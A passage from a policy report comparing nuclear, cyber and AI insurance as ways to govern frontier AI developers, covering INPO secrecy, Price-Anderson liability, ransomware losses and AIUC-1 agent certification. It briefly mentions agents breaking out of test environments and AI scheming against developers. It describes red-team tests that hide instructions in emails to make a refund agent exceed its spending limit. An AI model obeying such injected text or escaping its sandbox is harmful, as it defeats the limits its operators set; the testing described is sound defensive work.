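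Breitmaier did not say how much the factor can change the premium, but the premium is small. The NRC puts the 2025 average at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $45 a megawatt-hour earns about that much in a day. If a poor rating added 20 per cent, the operator would pay another $220,000 a year, or about five hours' sales. It might get some of that back, because ANI holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years and then returns part of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. The premium alone therefore gives an operator little reason to spend millions on a repair.

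ANI can put much more pressure on an operator by refusing to insure it. Large reactors must have liability cover, and no one else in the country sells it. ANI does turn business away. Palaia wrote that ANI was unlikely to insure existing Department of Energy sites because it would have little way to tell old contamination from new.

### Keeping the reviews secret

In 1991, INPO sent its plant evaluations directly to its member companies and one insurer, NEIL. ANI and other liability insurers received no copies. Breitmaier said that ANI now looks at INPO's work "when available". According to its website, ANI keeps in touch with both INPO and the NRC to avoid duplicating their inspections.

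From August 1990, NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations and check that the operator had reported every significant safety problem to the government. But they could not keep the evaluations, copy them for colleagues, or use them as grounds for regulatory action.

INPO gave GAO two reasons for this secrecy besides keeping staff candid. A company criticized in public would try to prove that it met the legal minimum instead of looking for ways to do better. Publication would also make INPO look like a second regulator, when its usefulness depended on operators seeing it as a helper.

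The secrecy was vulnerable because INPO gave some documents to the NRC, and the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested a set of INPO's reports on incidents at plants. INPO wrote these reports by asking employees for frank accounts of what had gone wrong, then sent the lessons to other operators. It gave the NRC copies on condition that nobody else would see them without INPO's consent.

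The NRC refused the request, and the case lasted eight years. The law exempts confidential business information, but under a 1974 precedent the government had to show that releasing it would probably either make such information harder for the government to obtain or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. A trial judge twice ruled for the NRC. Appeal judges twice sent the case back for better evidence that release would do harm, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The full appeals court then decided the case by seven votes to four.

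In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily make that kind of information public, even without proof that release would do harm. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent. The older test, which required such proof, still applied to information that companies had to hand over. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to prove competitive harm for that information too, which strengthened the position of companies that want to keep such records private.

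The case concerned incident reports and did not decide what would happen to the plant evaluations. The NRC's inspectors mostly avoided that question by reading the evaluations without taking them away. NRC staff told GAO that if they possessed an INPO report and the law required its release, they would release it. An insurer that wanted to share its findings on an AI developer with a government agency would also have to choose whether to let officials keep the document or only read it.

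Secrecy also kept some information from the public. The NRC publishes notices when a fault at one plant might affect others, and at the time it issued about 90 a year. About 12 times over two years, it decided not to publish one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, a type of pressure relief valve had been set wrongly at three plants. The operators knew, but the public did not learn that the problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

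### Who pays for an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure that money would be available to victims and to reassure companies that feared ruinous claims, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, explain. It requires operators to arrange compensation in advance and limits how much they can owe. The current extension runs until the end of 2065. These are the amounts the NRC gives:

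| Source of money | Most it would pay | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| ANI policy for the site | $500 million | From the first claim |
| Charge on every reactor in the scheme | About $158 million each, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | When claims pass $500 million |
| Extra charge of up to 5 per cent | About $7.9 million each, or $750 million in all | If a court finds that the other money may not be enough |
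| Congress | No fixed sum | If the industry's money runs out |

Suppose an accident at one plant does $3.35 billion of damage to its neighbours. ANI pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the other $2.85 billion, paying $30 million per reactor regardless of their plants' distance from the accident or safety records. An owner with ten reactors pays $300 million. If the damage came to $50 billion, the industry would pay a little over $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to give the victims further help.

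The charge on every reactor gives the owners a reason to care about each other's safety, and their potential bill is about thirty times ANI's. The nuclear advocate Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". He argues that the owners set up INPO after Three Mile Island because they realised they were in effect each other's insurers. That may have been part of the reason, though they also had to answer to a frightened public and a presidential commission.

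Three Mile Island remains the main test of the scheme. At the time, private insurers had $140 million available for the site. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers advanced them money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some people returned money, several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the money available, so other owners did not have to contribute.

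That is a good record for paying ordinary claims quickly. It is weak evidence of how insurers would handle a much larger accident, because the damage stayed mostly inside the plant. The accident also made the NRC worry that an owner might be unable to pay for its own clean-up, so it began requiring the on-site insurance that NEIL now provides.

### Peach Bottom

INPO found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but they went unfixed for more than a year despite its warnings. It studied the plant in December 1985 and identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Some operators had been reading unauthorised material at work. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote privately to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that standards were "unacceptably low", according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

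The NRC knew about some of this too. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 fine after a series of operators' mistakes, and complained of a "generally complacent attitude". On 24 March 1987 the agency received information that operators had been asleep in the control room, according to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

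Philadelphia Electric changed its leadership only after INPO became less discreet. In January 1988 Pate wrote again, describing the plant's history and its "serious performance problems". The company's president, Austin (1988), sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC later proposed its largest ever fine for the company, along with penalties for 33 operators.

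The case appears to be the one in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), the standard book on INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites Rees for an occasion when INPO got a company's two top executives removed by sharing its ignored warnings with the board and the NRC. This was exceptional, and it supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. INPO had found the trouble about fourteen months before the NRC closed the plant, perhaps because staff spoke to it freely, but its private warning achieved little until it was willing to go past the managers to the board and the NRC.

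The insurers' contribution is less clear. NEIL was receiving the evaluations by 1991. If it was already receiving them in 1986, it had the same warning as the chairman. The plant still kept running until the NRC intervened.

### Whether insurers made the plants safer

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) compares liability and property premiums with key measures of safety and finds that they are related. This is evidence that nuclear insurers pay attention to risk. But premiums and safety would be related even if operators ignored their premiums, because ANI's rating system is meant to charge safer plants less. To show that premiums improved safety, a study would need to find plants that changed their behaviour because their premiums changed.

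Insurance pools had covered American reactors since 1957, but they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident more than twenty years later. After the accident, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added requirements and kept up thousands of inspections a year. Every operator had also just seen what an accident could do to the whole business. These changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate.

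Researchers who have studied the industry tend to credit INPO. The economists Wolak and Taylor write that it provides comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. Trout, drawing on Rees's work, writes that the industry could regulate itself because of peer pressure, the constant threat of government action, and the risk that one bad plant would destroy public trust in all of them. None of these conditions depends much on an insurer's prices.

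The insurers probably matter most because they make INPO difficult to leave. The NRC requires operators to buy on-site cover, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL requires its members to join INPO, as Trout reports from Gudgel's doctoral research. Membership is therefore close to compulsory, although INPO calls itself voluntary. NEIL's requirement does contribute to safety, but it would achieve much less if operators could buy cover elsewhere.

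In 1982 the NRC, the public regulator, cut its special management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff thought INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive, so this may have been a sensible use of inspectors. But it replaced some public inspections with reviews that the plants' neighbours could not read. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

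### What AI development has in common

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped in nuclear power. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could all agree on standards and notice if one ignored them. They also share a reputation, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on the others. They already have minor accidents to learn from, such as the agents that broke out of their test environments. A confidential network like INPO's could collect reports of these incidents and send the lessons to every developer.

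Peer review would be much harder to copy in AI. For most of INPO's early years, electricity companies sold power in separate territories and did not compete for customers, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants. AI developers are direct rivals, and a visiting engineer from a competitor would learn what the host most wants to hide. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the electricity industry have put pressure on safety regulation there too. ANI's approach suits AI better in this respect, because its inspectors work for the insurer, not another operator.

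AI developers also have no equivalent of the shared bill. If one company's model causes $3 billion of damage, its rivals owe nothing and may gain customers. A mutual owned by the developers could create a shared bill by contract, but only for the companies that joined. The federal government does not require developers to buy liability insurance either, so they can shop around as buyers of directors' and officers' cover do. ANI, by contrast, has no competitor in its main business, so it can be unpopular without losing customers to another insurer.

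The NRC's power to close a plant may be the most important condition that AI lacks. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, which might share its project evaluations with insurers and the government. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, thought such a body could fill the gap if a regulatory authority backed it very strongly. The Peach Bottom case supports his view, since the NRC had to close the plant after more than a year of private warnings.

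A slow warning is also less dangerous when the inspected system stays the same. A reactor runs for decades, and an inspector who returns after 17 months finds the same pumps and pipes. An AI developer may replace its most capable model several times in that period.

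## How cyber insurers assess companies they cannot inspect

Cyber insurers have spent more than two decades trying to judge computer systems, which change much faster than reactors. A cyber policy pays for the costs of a break-in, such as lost business, ransoms, and lawsuits by people whose data the attackers stole. American insurers had about 4.4 million policies in force in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. By the report's figures, the average primary policy (one that covers only cyber risk and pays first) brought in about $2,500 a year. That might buy a day or two of a security consultant's time, so insurers needed cheaper ways than a visit to tell careful companies from careless ones.

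### What an underwriter can find out

Suppose a distributor of medical supplies wants $10 million of cover. Its staff need a password and a code from their phones to log in from home, but the IT department forgot to apply this rule to a former supplier's account. Anyone who has that account's password can enter the network.

The underwriter starts with a questionnaire, with dozens of questions about encryption, software updates, plans for responding to an attack, and multi-factor authentication (such as a code sent to a phone). The distributor honestly answers that it uses multi-factor authentication. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes this gap, where a company has the control but forgot to enable it for some old accounts. Other applicants may overstate their defences, as Travelers alleged in the case that ended in rescission.

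The insurer can also scan the distributor from outside. Its software checks which of the distributor's login pages anyone can reach over the internet, whether the programs behind them have known flaws, and sometimes whether criminals are selling staff passwords. A scan may turn up a neglected server that the distributor left off the form. It won't show which accounts work without a code, whether the backups work, or whether anyone reads the alarms at night. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, and that some have partnerships with large cloud providers, which already hold much of the information the insurers need. A provider that handles the distributor's logins could find the forgotten account.

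Past claims help the insurer set a price. It multiplies the number of claims per policy by the average cost of a claim:

expected cost per policy = claims per policy × average cost per claim

If one distributor in a hundred makes a claim each year, and the average claim costs $400,000, the insurer expects to pay $4,000 per policy and might charge $8,000. That price can be right for distributors as a group, but it gives no information about the one with the forgotten account. The calculation also relies on attackers behaving next year as they did last year.

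For a large buyer, the underwriter usually meets the head of security as well. Asking which accounts can log in without a code will tell the underwriter more than the form did, and the underwriter can judge whether the head of security knows the network well. But the underwriter won't hear about an account that everyone at the company has forgotten.

### Early hopes and cheap cover

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in any American state to require companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned their data had been stolen sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put a breached firm's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people.

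In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. The department hoped, much as Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that year, that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and update their requirements every year, whereas a government rule could take many years to change. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage showing that computer security researchers had expected much the same.

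For several years insurers could make money without examining companies closely. The usual measure of their results is the loss ratio, claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout puts the normal target at 40 to 60 per cent, since premiums also have to cover other costs and profit. The rating agency Fitch found that stand-alone cyber policies averaged 42 per cent from 2015 to 2019, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Claims, Payments Grew Rapidly in Recent Years* (2022). The American ratio was 32.4 per cent even in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide. Trout says that premiums typically run from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the policy limit, so the distributor's $10 million of cover would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, which leaves little money for a close examination.

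### The ransomware losses

Around 2019, criminals began making far more money from ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Insurers had not anticipated the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected that claims and legal defence for policies sold through the Lloyd's market in London in 2019 would eventually cost 129 per cent of the premiums, compared with 37 per cent for policies sold in 2015.

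This is how the American market changed:

| Year | Premiums written by US-based insurers | Change on the year before | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.3 billion | | 44.6% |
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | +22% | 66.9% |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | +75% | 66.4% |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | +50% | 40–50% |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 0% | 40–50% |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | −2% | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | +6% | 53.0% |

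The premiums up to 2024 come from NAIC. The loss ratios for 2019 to 2021 come from Insurance Journal and NAIC (2022) and cover only the twenty largest groups. The American Academy of Actuaries gives a single range for 2022 to 2024, and the last two ratios come from AM Best. Because the sources and coverage differ, small differences between the rows mean little.

The number of cyber policies fell by 6.8 per cent in 2021 while premiums rose by three-quarters. The average premium per policy rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022. Insurers also raised deductibles (the part of a loss the customer pays) and put lower limits on some kinds of loss. Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* lists what insurers demanded as a minimum in those years: multi-factor authentication, encryption, an incident response plan, tighter control of administrators'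 accounts, and software that watches each computer for intruders. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) notes that some policies also exclude claims that result from the customer's failure to maintain adequate security.

Prices then fell again. The first quarter of 2026 was the eighth in a row with cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Most of the apparent growth in 2025 came from one insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to the United States. Fitch reported growth of nearly 11 per cent and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). The two agencies agree that losses are getting worse. Claims by outsiders against insured companies are rising by 30 per cent and take longer to settle,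 so the cost of the 2025 policies may still grow. The AM Best analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that insurers raised prices immediately after the ransomware surge, but are now cutting them faster while losses rise.

### Why prices did not reward safer companies

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability but did little to strengthen their security. Their second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), gives the reasons in more detail. Most companies did not have to report attacks other than thefts of personal data, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened. Questionnaires did not show how well a company had set up its defences. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which defences worked best, even in their own claims files. Most therefore set premiums by revenue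 and industry, so a distributor that improved its security saved little or nothing on its premium.

Competition made this worse. Insurers sometimes hired technical firms to examine applicants, but brokers and customers pressed for quick, unintrusive checks and could take their business elsewhere. The same pressure weakened directors' and officers' insurers.

It is less clear whether insurers dropped their security demands as prices fell. Risk & Insurance's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* warns that a factory with outdated control systems might now get broad cover without a thorough assessment. An industry source quoted by Insurance Business saw no retreat on controls but worried that they were not keeping up with attacks that use AI. OODA Loop's *Cyber Insurers Focus on Speed as AI Rewrites Security* reports that insurers are also asking more specific questions, including how quickly a company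 can respond to an attack. These are impressions from people in the trade, and none measures how many applicants insurers turned away before and after prices fell. The loss ratios do show that insurers kept cutting prices as their results worsened, and insurers in that position have a strong reason not to annoy customers.

### Lawyers who keep the findings off paper

Insurers should learn most after an attack, when investigators work out how the intruder got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often hinder this learning. The study drew on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. A lawyer commonly takes charge of the whole response, partly to keep what the investigators write under legal privilege. To protect the client in later lawsuits,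 the lawyer may limit what the company's staff and outside investigators put in writing.

In the distributor's case, the investigators might explain the forgotten account in a phone call and never write a report. The distributor would probably close the account, but its insurer would have no record of which defences were in place, so it could not add the case to the evidence about what works. Insurers often supply these lawyers because a written finding of carelessness could make a lawsuit far more expensive.

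A companion study, Lessons Lost, drew on 69 expert interviews and data on commercial relationships in the trade, and used an online workshop to check its findings. Interviews on this scale are good evidence that the practice exists and of why people follow it, but they cannot show how often it leads to another attack. The practice also depends on American law. Daniel Woods told The Stack that the extreme version is much less common in the United Kingdom, where companies face fewer lawsuits after a breach.

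### Trout's reply

Trout, the AIUC researcher, accepts the point about lawyers and thinks only laws that require disclosure and assign liability clearly can fix the problem. But he rejects the broader conclusion for three main reasons.

Cyber insurers have kept their losses under control. In Trout's figures for 2015 to 2017, only the worst-hit 5 per cent of insurers selling large, complex policies had loss ratios above 100 per cent, and they usually recovered within a year or two. He attributes the bad results of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminals exploited the poorly protected connections of staff who had begun working from home.

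An insurer can require a precaution even if it cannot price its effect. It may not know whether multi-factor authentication cuts the risk by 20 per cent or 60 per cent, but it can refuse to insure a company that does not use it. Even a crude premium rises as a company grows, which gives the company some reason not to expand recklessly.

The pandemic explanation is only partly convincing. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so it began before most staff went home, although the loss ratios of the largest American insurers jumped only in 2020. The Lloyd's figure is inconclusive because a policy sold late in 2019 ran through most of 2020. Even if the pandemic was the main cause, it shows a weakness in yearly underwriting. By April 2020, offices no longer worked the way they had described in questionnaires from autumn 2019, and insurers could not tell which customers had left their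 new remote connections unprotected.

Loss ratios also depend on what insurers refuse to cover. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped to keep cyber insurance profitable. Charging more improves the ratio too. American premiums rose by half between 2021 and 2022. If claims had cost the same in both years, that rise would have cut the ratio from 66 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is within the range the actuaries report. The recovery therefore does not show that insurers prevented any attacks.

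### Whether the required controls worked

Multi-factor authentication ought to help. The 2024 report from NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, says that insurers' tighter terms led to better security practices, and AM Best says in Reinsurance News that these practices are helping to contain losses. Neither compares companies that adopted a control because an insurer required it with similar companies that did not.

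Such a comparison matters because insurers' customers can become safer on average without any company improving its security. About 270,000 policies disappeared in 2021. Some of the policyholders probably found the price too high, and others may have failed to meet the new requirements. If the least secure companies lost their cover, insurers' claims would fall even though those companies were just as easy to attack.

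In 2024, the number of claims rose by almost 40 per cent while the number of policies stayed flat, so claims went from about 8 per 1,000 policies to about 11. A new reporting form could explain some of the increase, and insurers closed roughly three in four claims without paying anything. Meanwhile, the average ransom paid by clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 per cent, which NAIC links to better controls and negotiation. Both changes would make sense if controls such as reliable backups reduced victims' losses without making attacks rarer. Police operations against ransomware gangs could also have reduced the payments.

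A better test would use policy renewal dates. If an insurer began requiring multi-factor authentication in July, customers that renewed in June could wait almost a year to adopt it, while those renewing in July would have to adopt it immediately. If the July group then had noticeably fewer break-ins, the requirement would probably be the reason. Insurers have the data for this test if their lawyers allowed them to record it.

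### What carries over to AI developers

The cost of close inspection should be a much smaller problem with frontier developers. There are only a few, and Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. A $200 million policy would bring in $12 million to $20 million a year, enough to pay for engineers to spend months at the developer's offices. Trout also points out that testers can deliberately attack a working AI model to find its faults, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

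For released models, an insurer could copy the outside scan by sending daily test requests through the same service customers use. This would help it track a risk that changes during the policy year. The insurer would still need inside access to assess models that only the developer's staff can use.

Cyber insurers did not learn which defences work best even from millions of policies and tens of thousands of claims a year. An insurer covering six AI developers would have far less data and might go ten years without a large claim. It would instead have to study how an accident could happen and whether the safeguards would stop it, as nuclear insurers' engineers do.

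Intelligent opponents make cyber risk hard to predict. Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer of them, except where an AI system schemes against its developer. That is a large exception for the most capable models. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that accidental harm should in theory be easier to predict, but think AI is changing too quickly for past losses to be much help in predicting future ones.

AI insurers also lack agreed safeguards to require against the larger dangers. Cyber insurers could require multi-factor authentication because specialists already agreed on what it did. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protections against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. That is a sensible requirement for a known problem, but the larger dangers are harder to address. An insurer could require a developer to test each model before staff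 use it, but experts have not agreed which results would show that the model is safe.

Developers would also find it easier than the distributor to resist an insurer's demands, because each would be one of the insurer's largest customers and could afford to leave. AM Best's Fred Eslami says in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that large companies have already moved some or all of their cyber risk into captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A developer that objected to its insurer's engineers could do the same unless the law required outside insurance.

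The lawyers would probably be just as cautious about an American AI developer. An insurer could make cover conditional on a full written account of every serious incident, but the developer would know that people suing it might obtain the document. Trout and his critics largely agree that the remedy is to require incident reporting by law, because companies would then gain less by keeping findings off paper and insurers would get data they can't collect alone. Both sides welcomed California's 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report on their risks and safeguards. A comparable rule for cybersecurity took much longer. Congress passed its law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, twenty years after California's breach law.

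## What AI insurers test and cover today

A few firms now sell insurance written for AI, and some test the AI before covering it. Most of their customers use AI at work or build products on a frontier developer's model. The testing goes further than a cyber insurer's questionnaire or outside scan, so it gives some idea of what an insurer could do inside a frontier developer.

### The firms and their policies

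The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018, according to CSIS. Munich Re and the customer agree how accurate an AI system should be at a particular task, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. For example, if a bank's software for spotting forged cheques has an agreed error rate of 2 per cent but gets 5 per cent of cheques wrong, the bank is paid without having to prove that anybody was careless. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance, says in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that no technical fix can fully prevent such errors, because AI systems are statistical models.

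Armilla covers a wider range of failures, including false statements by chatbots and breaches of regulations. It is a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and compares the customer's risk management with international standards. Armilla will not cover medical diagnosis or mental health apps, where wrong answers could be among the most harmful.

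Testudo, a British firm, insures companies against lawsuits over generative AI. It told Insurance Times that it can quote a price the same day because it does not need to connect to a customer's systems. It relies instead on a database of AI lawsuits, regulatory changes and incidents (Mixides, 2025, *Testudo launches AI insurance underwriting platform backed by Lloyd's Lab*). By Testudo's count, the total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Such data can show which kinds of company get sued, but it would do little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one in the same business. Cyber insurers that set prices by revenue and industry had the same problem.

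AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, is also a managing general agent. It insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and links the insurance to a certificate.

| Firm | Main buyers | What it examines | What makes the policy pay | Highest limit reported | Who pays the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Companies that design or use AI models | The model's accuracy at an agreed task | Accuracy falls below the agreed level | $50 million | Munich Re |
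| Armilla | Businesses that use AI | The model's weaknesses and the customer's risk management | Poor performance, false output or a regulatory breach | $25 million | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through the Lloyd's market |
| AIUC | Companies that build AI agents | The working agent, its code and the company's procedures | Harm from the agent's actions, such as wrong information | $50 million | Partner insurers |
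| Testudo | Medium and large companies that use generative AI | Records of lawsuits and incidents | A legal claim made while the policy runs | $9.25 million | Insurers including Atrium and QBE |

The Testudo limit is the least certain of these figures, because it comes from Agent Insured, an unattributed website.

Larger insurers have also started to offer AI cover. HSB, a Munich Re company, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. One of HSB's examples is water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide for an appliance. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines in June. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for companies whose AI-generated content infringes other people's rights.

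### An assessment under AIUC-1

Of these firms, AIUC has publicly described the most thorough assessment, which follows a standard called AIUC-1. For example, a software firm might sell shops an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. If a large retailer wants independent evidence that the agent is safe before buying it, the firm can apply for a certificate.

The firm begins by choosing what to certify. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the firm decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. If the firm certifies its email agent but leaves out a newer version that can also cancel orders, the certificate does not cover the newer version. AIUC then compares the firm's existing safeguards with the standard, row by row, and quotes a price. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's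 founders, confirmed in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that the yearly cost is five to six figures.

According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements, which break down into 130 controls, half of them mandatory. For the refund agent, the controls might include a filter that checks each answer against the shop's real refund policy, a limit on what the agent can pay out without a person's approval, and a log of its actions. The Cloud Security Alliance says that AIUC's team helps the firm fill any gaps before testing begins.

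AIUC then attacks the working agent with thousands of test messages, many based on real failures. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. A tester might insist that the shop promised a refund, or hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to ignore its spending limit. Kvist said that up to 25 per cent of some kinds of attack succeed in the first round, and that fixes often cut that rate by 90 per cent.

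That would cut the successes from 250 in every 1,000 attempts to 25, but a thief who can send 1,000 emails in an afternoon would still get 25 refunds. The firm has also had a chance to prepare for the attacks in the later rounds. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised a study in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call and depends on how much assurance customers will pay for. The number of tests can also mislead. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, notes that the standard's 5,000 or more scenarios include many versions of the same attack.

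An outside auditor, which the firm chooses from those AIUC has accredited, then reviews the evidence. Sensiba, one of these auditors, says the evidence includes the agent's code, settings and logs. If the agent passes, the firm gets a full report, a certificate that lasts a year, and a badge for its marketing. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, while Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC issues it. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

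The firm can then buy a policy separately. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and it may update the standard each quarter to include new kinds of attack. The refund agent would go through about five rounds of testing in the 17 months that INPO left between visits to a nuclear plant. According to Why You Should Join, a promotional profile of AIUC, safer systems get better insurance terms as these results come in. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so the retailer cannot tell in advance how long a failed agent would keep its badge.

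### What the insurer and the public receive

Rajiv Dattani, the other AIUC co-founder interviewed, said insurers can put the test results straight into their pricing models. The tests show how often and in what ways the agent fails, and insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a court case costs. The results are much better information than a ticked box on a form, but insurers still have to guess how often real customers and criminals will behave like AIUC's testers.

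A business considering buying the agent can ask to see the full report. Zeltser advises asking for the latest quarterly results too, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Everyone else sees the badge and whatever the seller publishes.

The best-documented customer is ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices and telephone agents. In February 2026 it became the first to have a policy based on AIUC-1, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, for instance when an agent gives a caller wrong information. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, reports that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, "demonstrating robustness". He does not give the number of failures, the policy limit or the exclusions.

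He also describes how Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website and ElevenLabs customer, had its telephone agent certified in four weeks. Its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. Companies that build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to three-quarters of the requirements already met, which would explain much of the speed. The accounting firm KPMG has also announced a certificate. An outsider could not use these announcements to compare one certified agent with another.

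### Who loses money if the tests are wrong

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, as Weil does with IVOs. The comparison also fits the auditors, since companies choose the auditors who assess them.

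AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. The insurers behind the policies pay AIUC based on their profits, so heavy claims would reduce AIUC's income. But AIUC does not pay the claims. The insurers do, and Mindgard names Beazley, a large cyber insurer, as one of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm like AIUC arranges policies worth $10 million a year in premiums. The insurers pay it $1 million in commission whatever happens, and another $1 million if claims stay low. It also earns $4 million by certifying 40 customers at $100,000 each. If one badly tested agent causes a $50 million claim, the firm loses its $1 million bonus but keeps the other $5 million, while the insurers lose about $41 million.

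Kvist's stronger point is that insurers would refuse to work with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. That is a serious threat to a young company, but it encourages careful testing only if insurers can tell poor testing from bad luck, which is difficult after a single large claim. Insurers therefore need to check AIUC's work themselves, at least occasionally.

Their own stake in any one customer is also modest. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. A $50 million limit is about a tenth of that.

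AIUC also has close ties to the companies that an insurer of frontier AI would have to judge. Kvist was Anthropic's first commercial hire, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann has invested in AIUC, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Nat Friedman, the lead investor in AIUC's first $15 million, later joined Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic's deputy head of security has helped with the standard, and Labenz, who conducted the interview, is also an investor. AIUC has since raised $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

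Some of these ties bring useful expertise. Dattani, for example, used to help run METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. There is no evidence that AIUC has favoured anyone. The ties matter little while it certifies AI agents that handle refunds, but they would matter a great deal if it had to decide whether to refuse Anthropic a certificate.

### General insurers pull back

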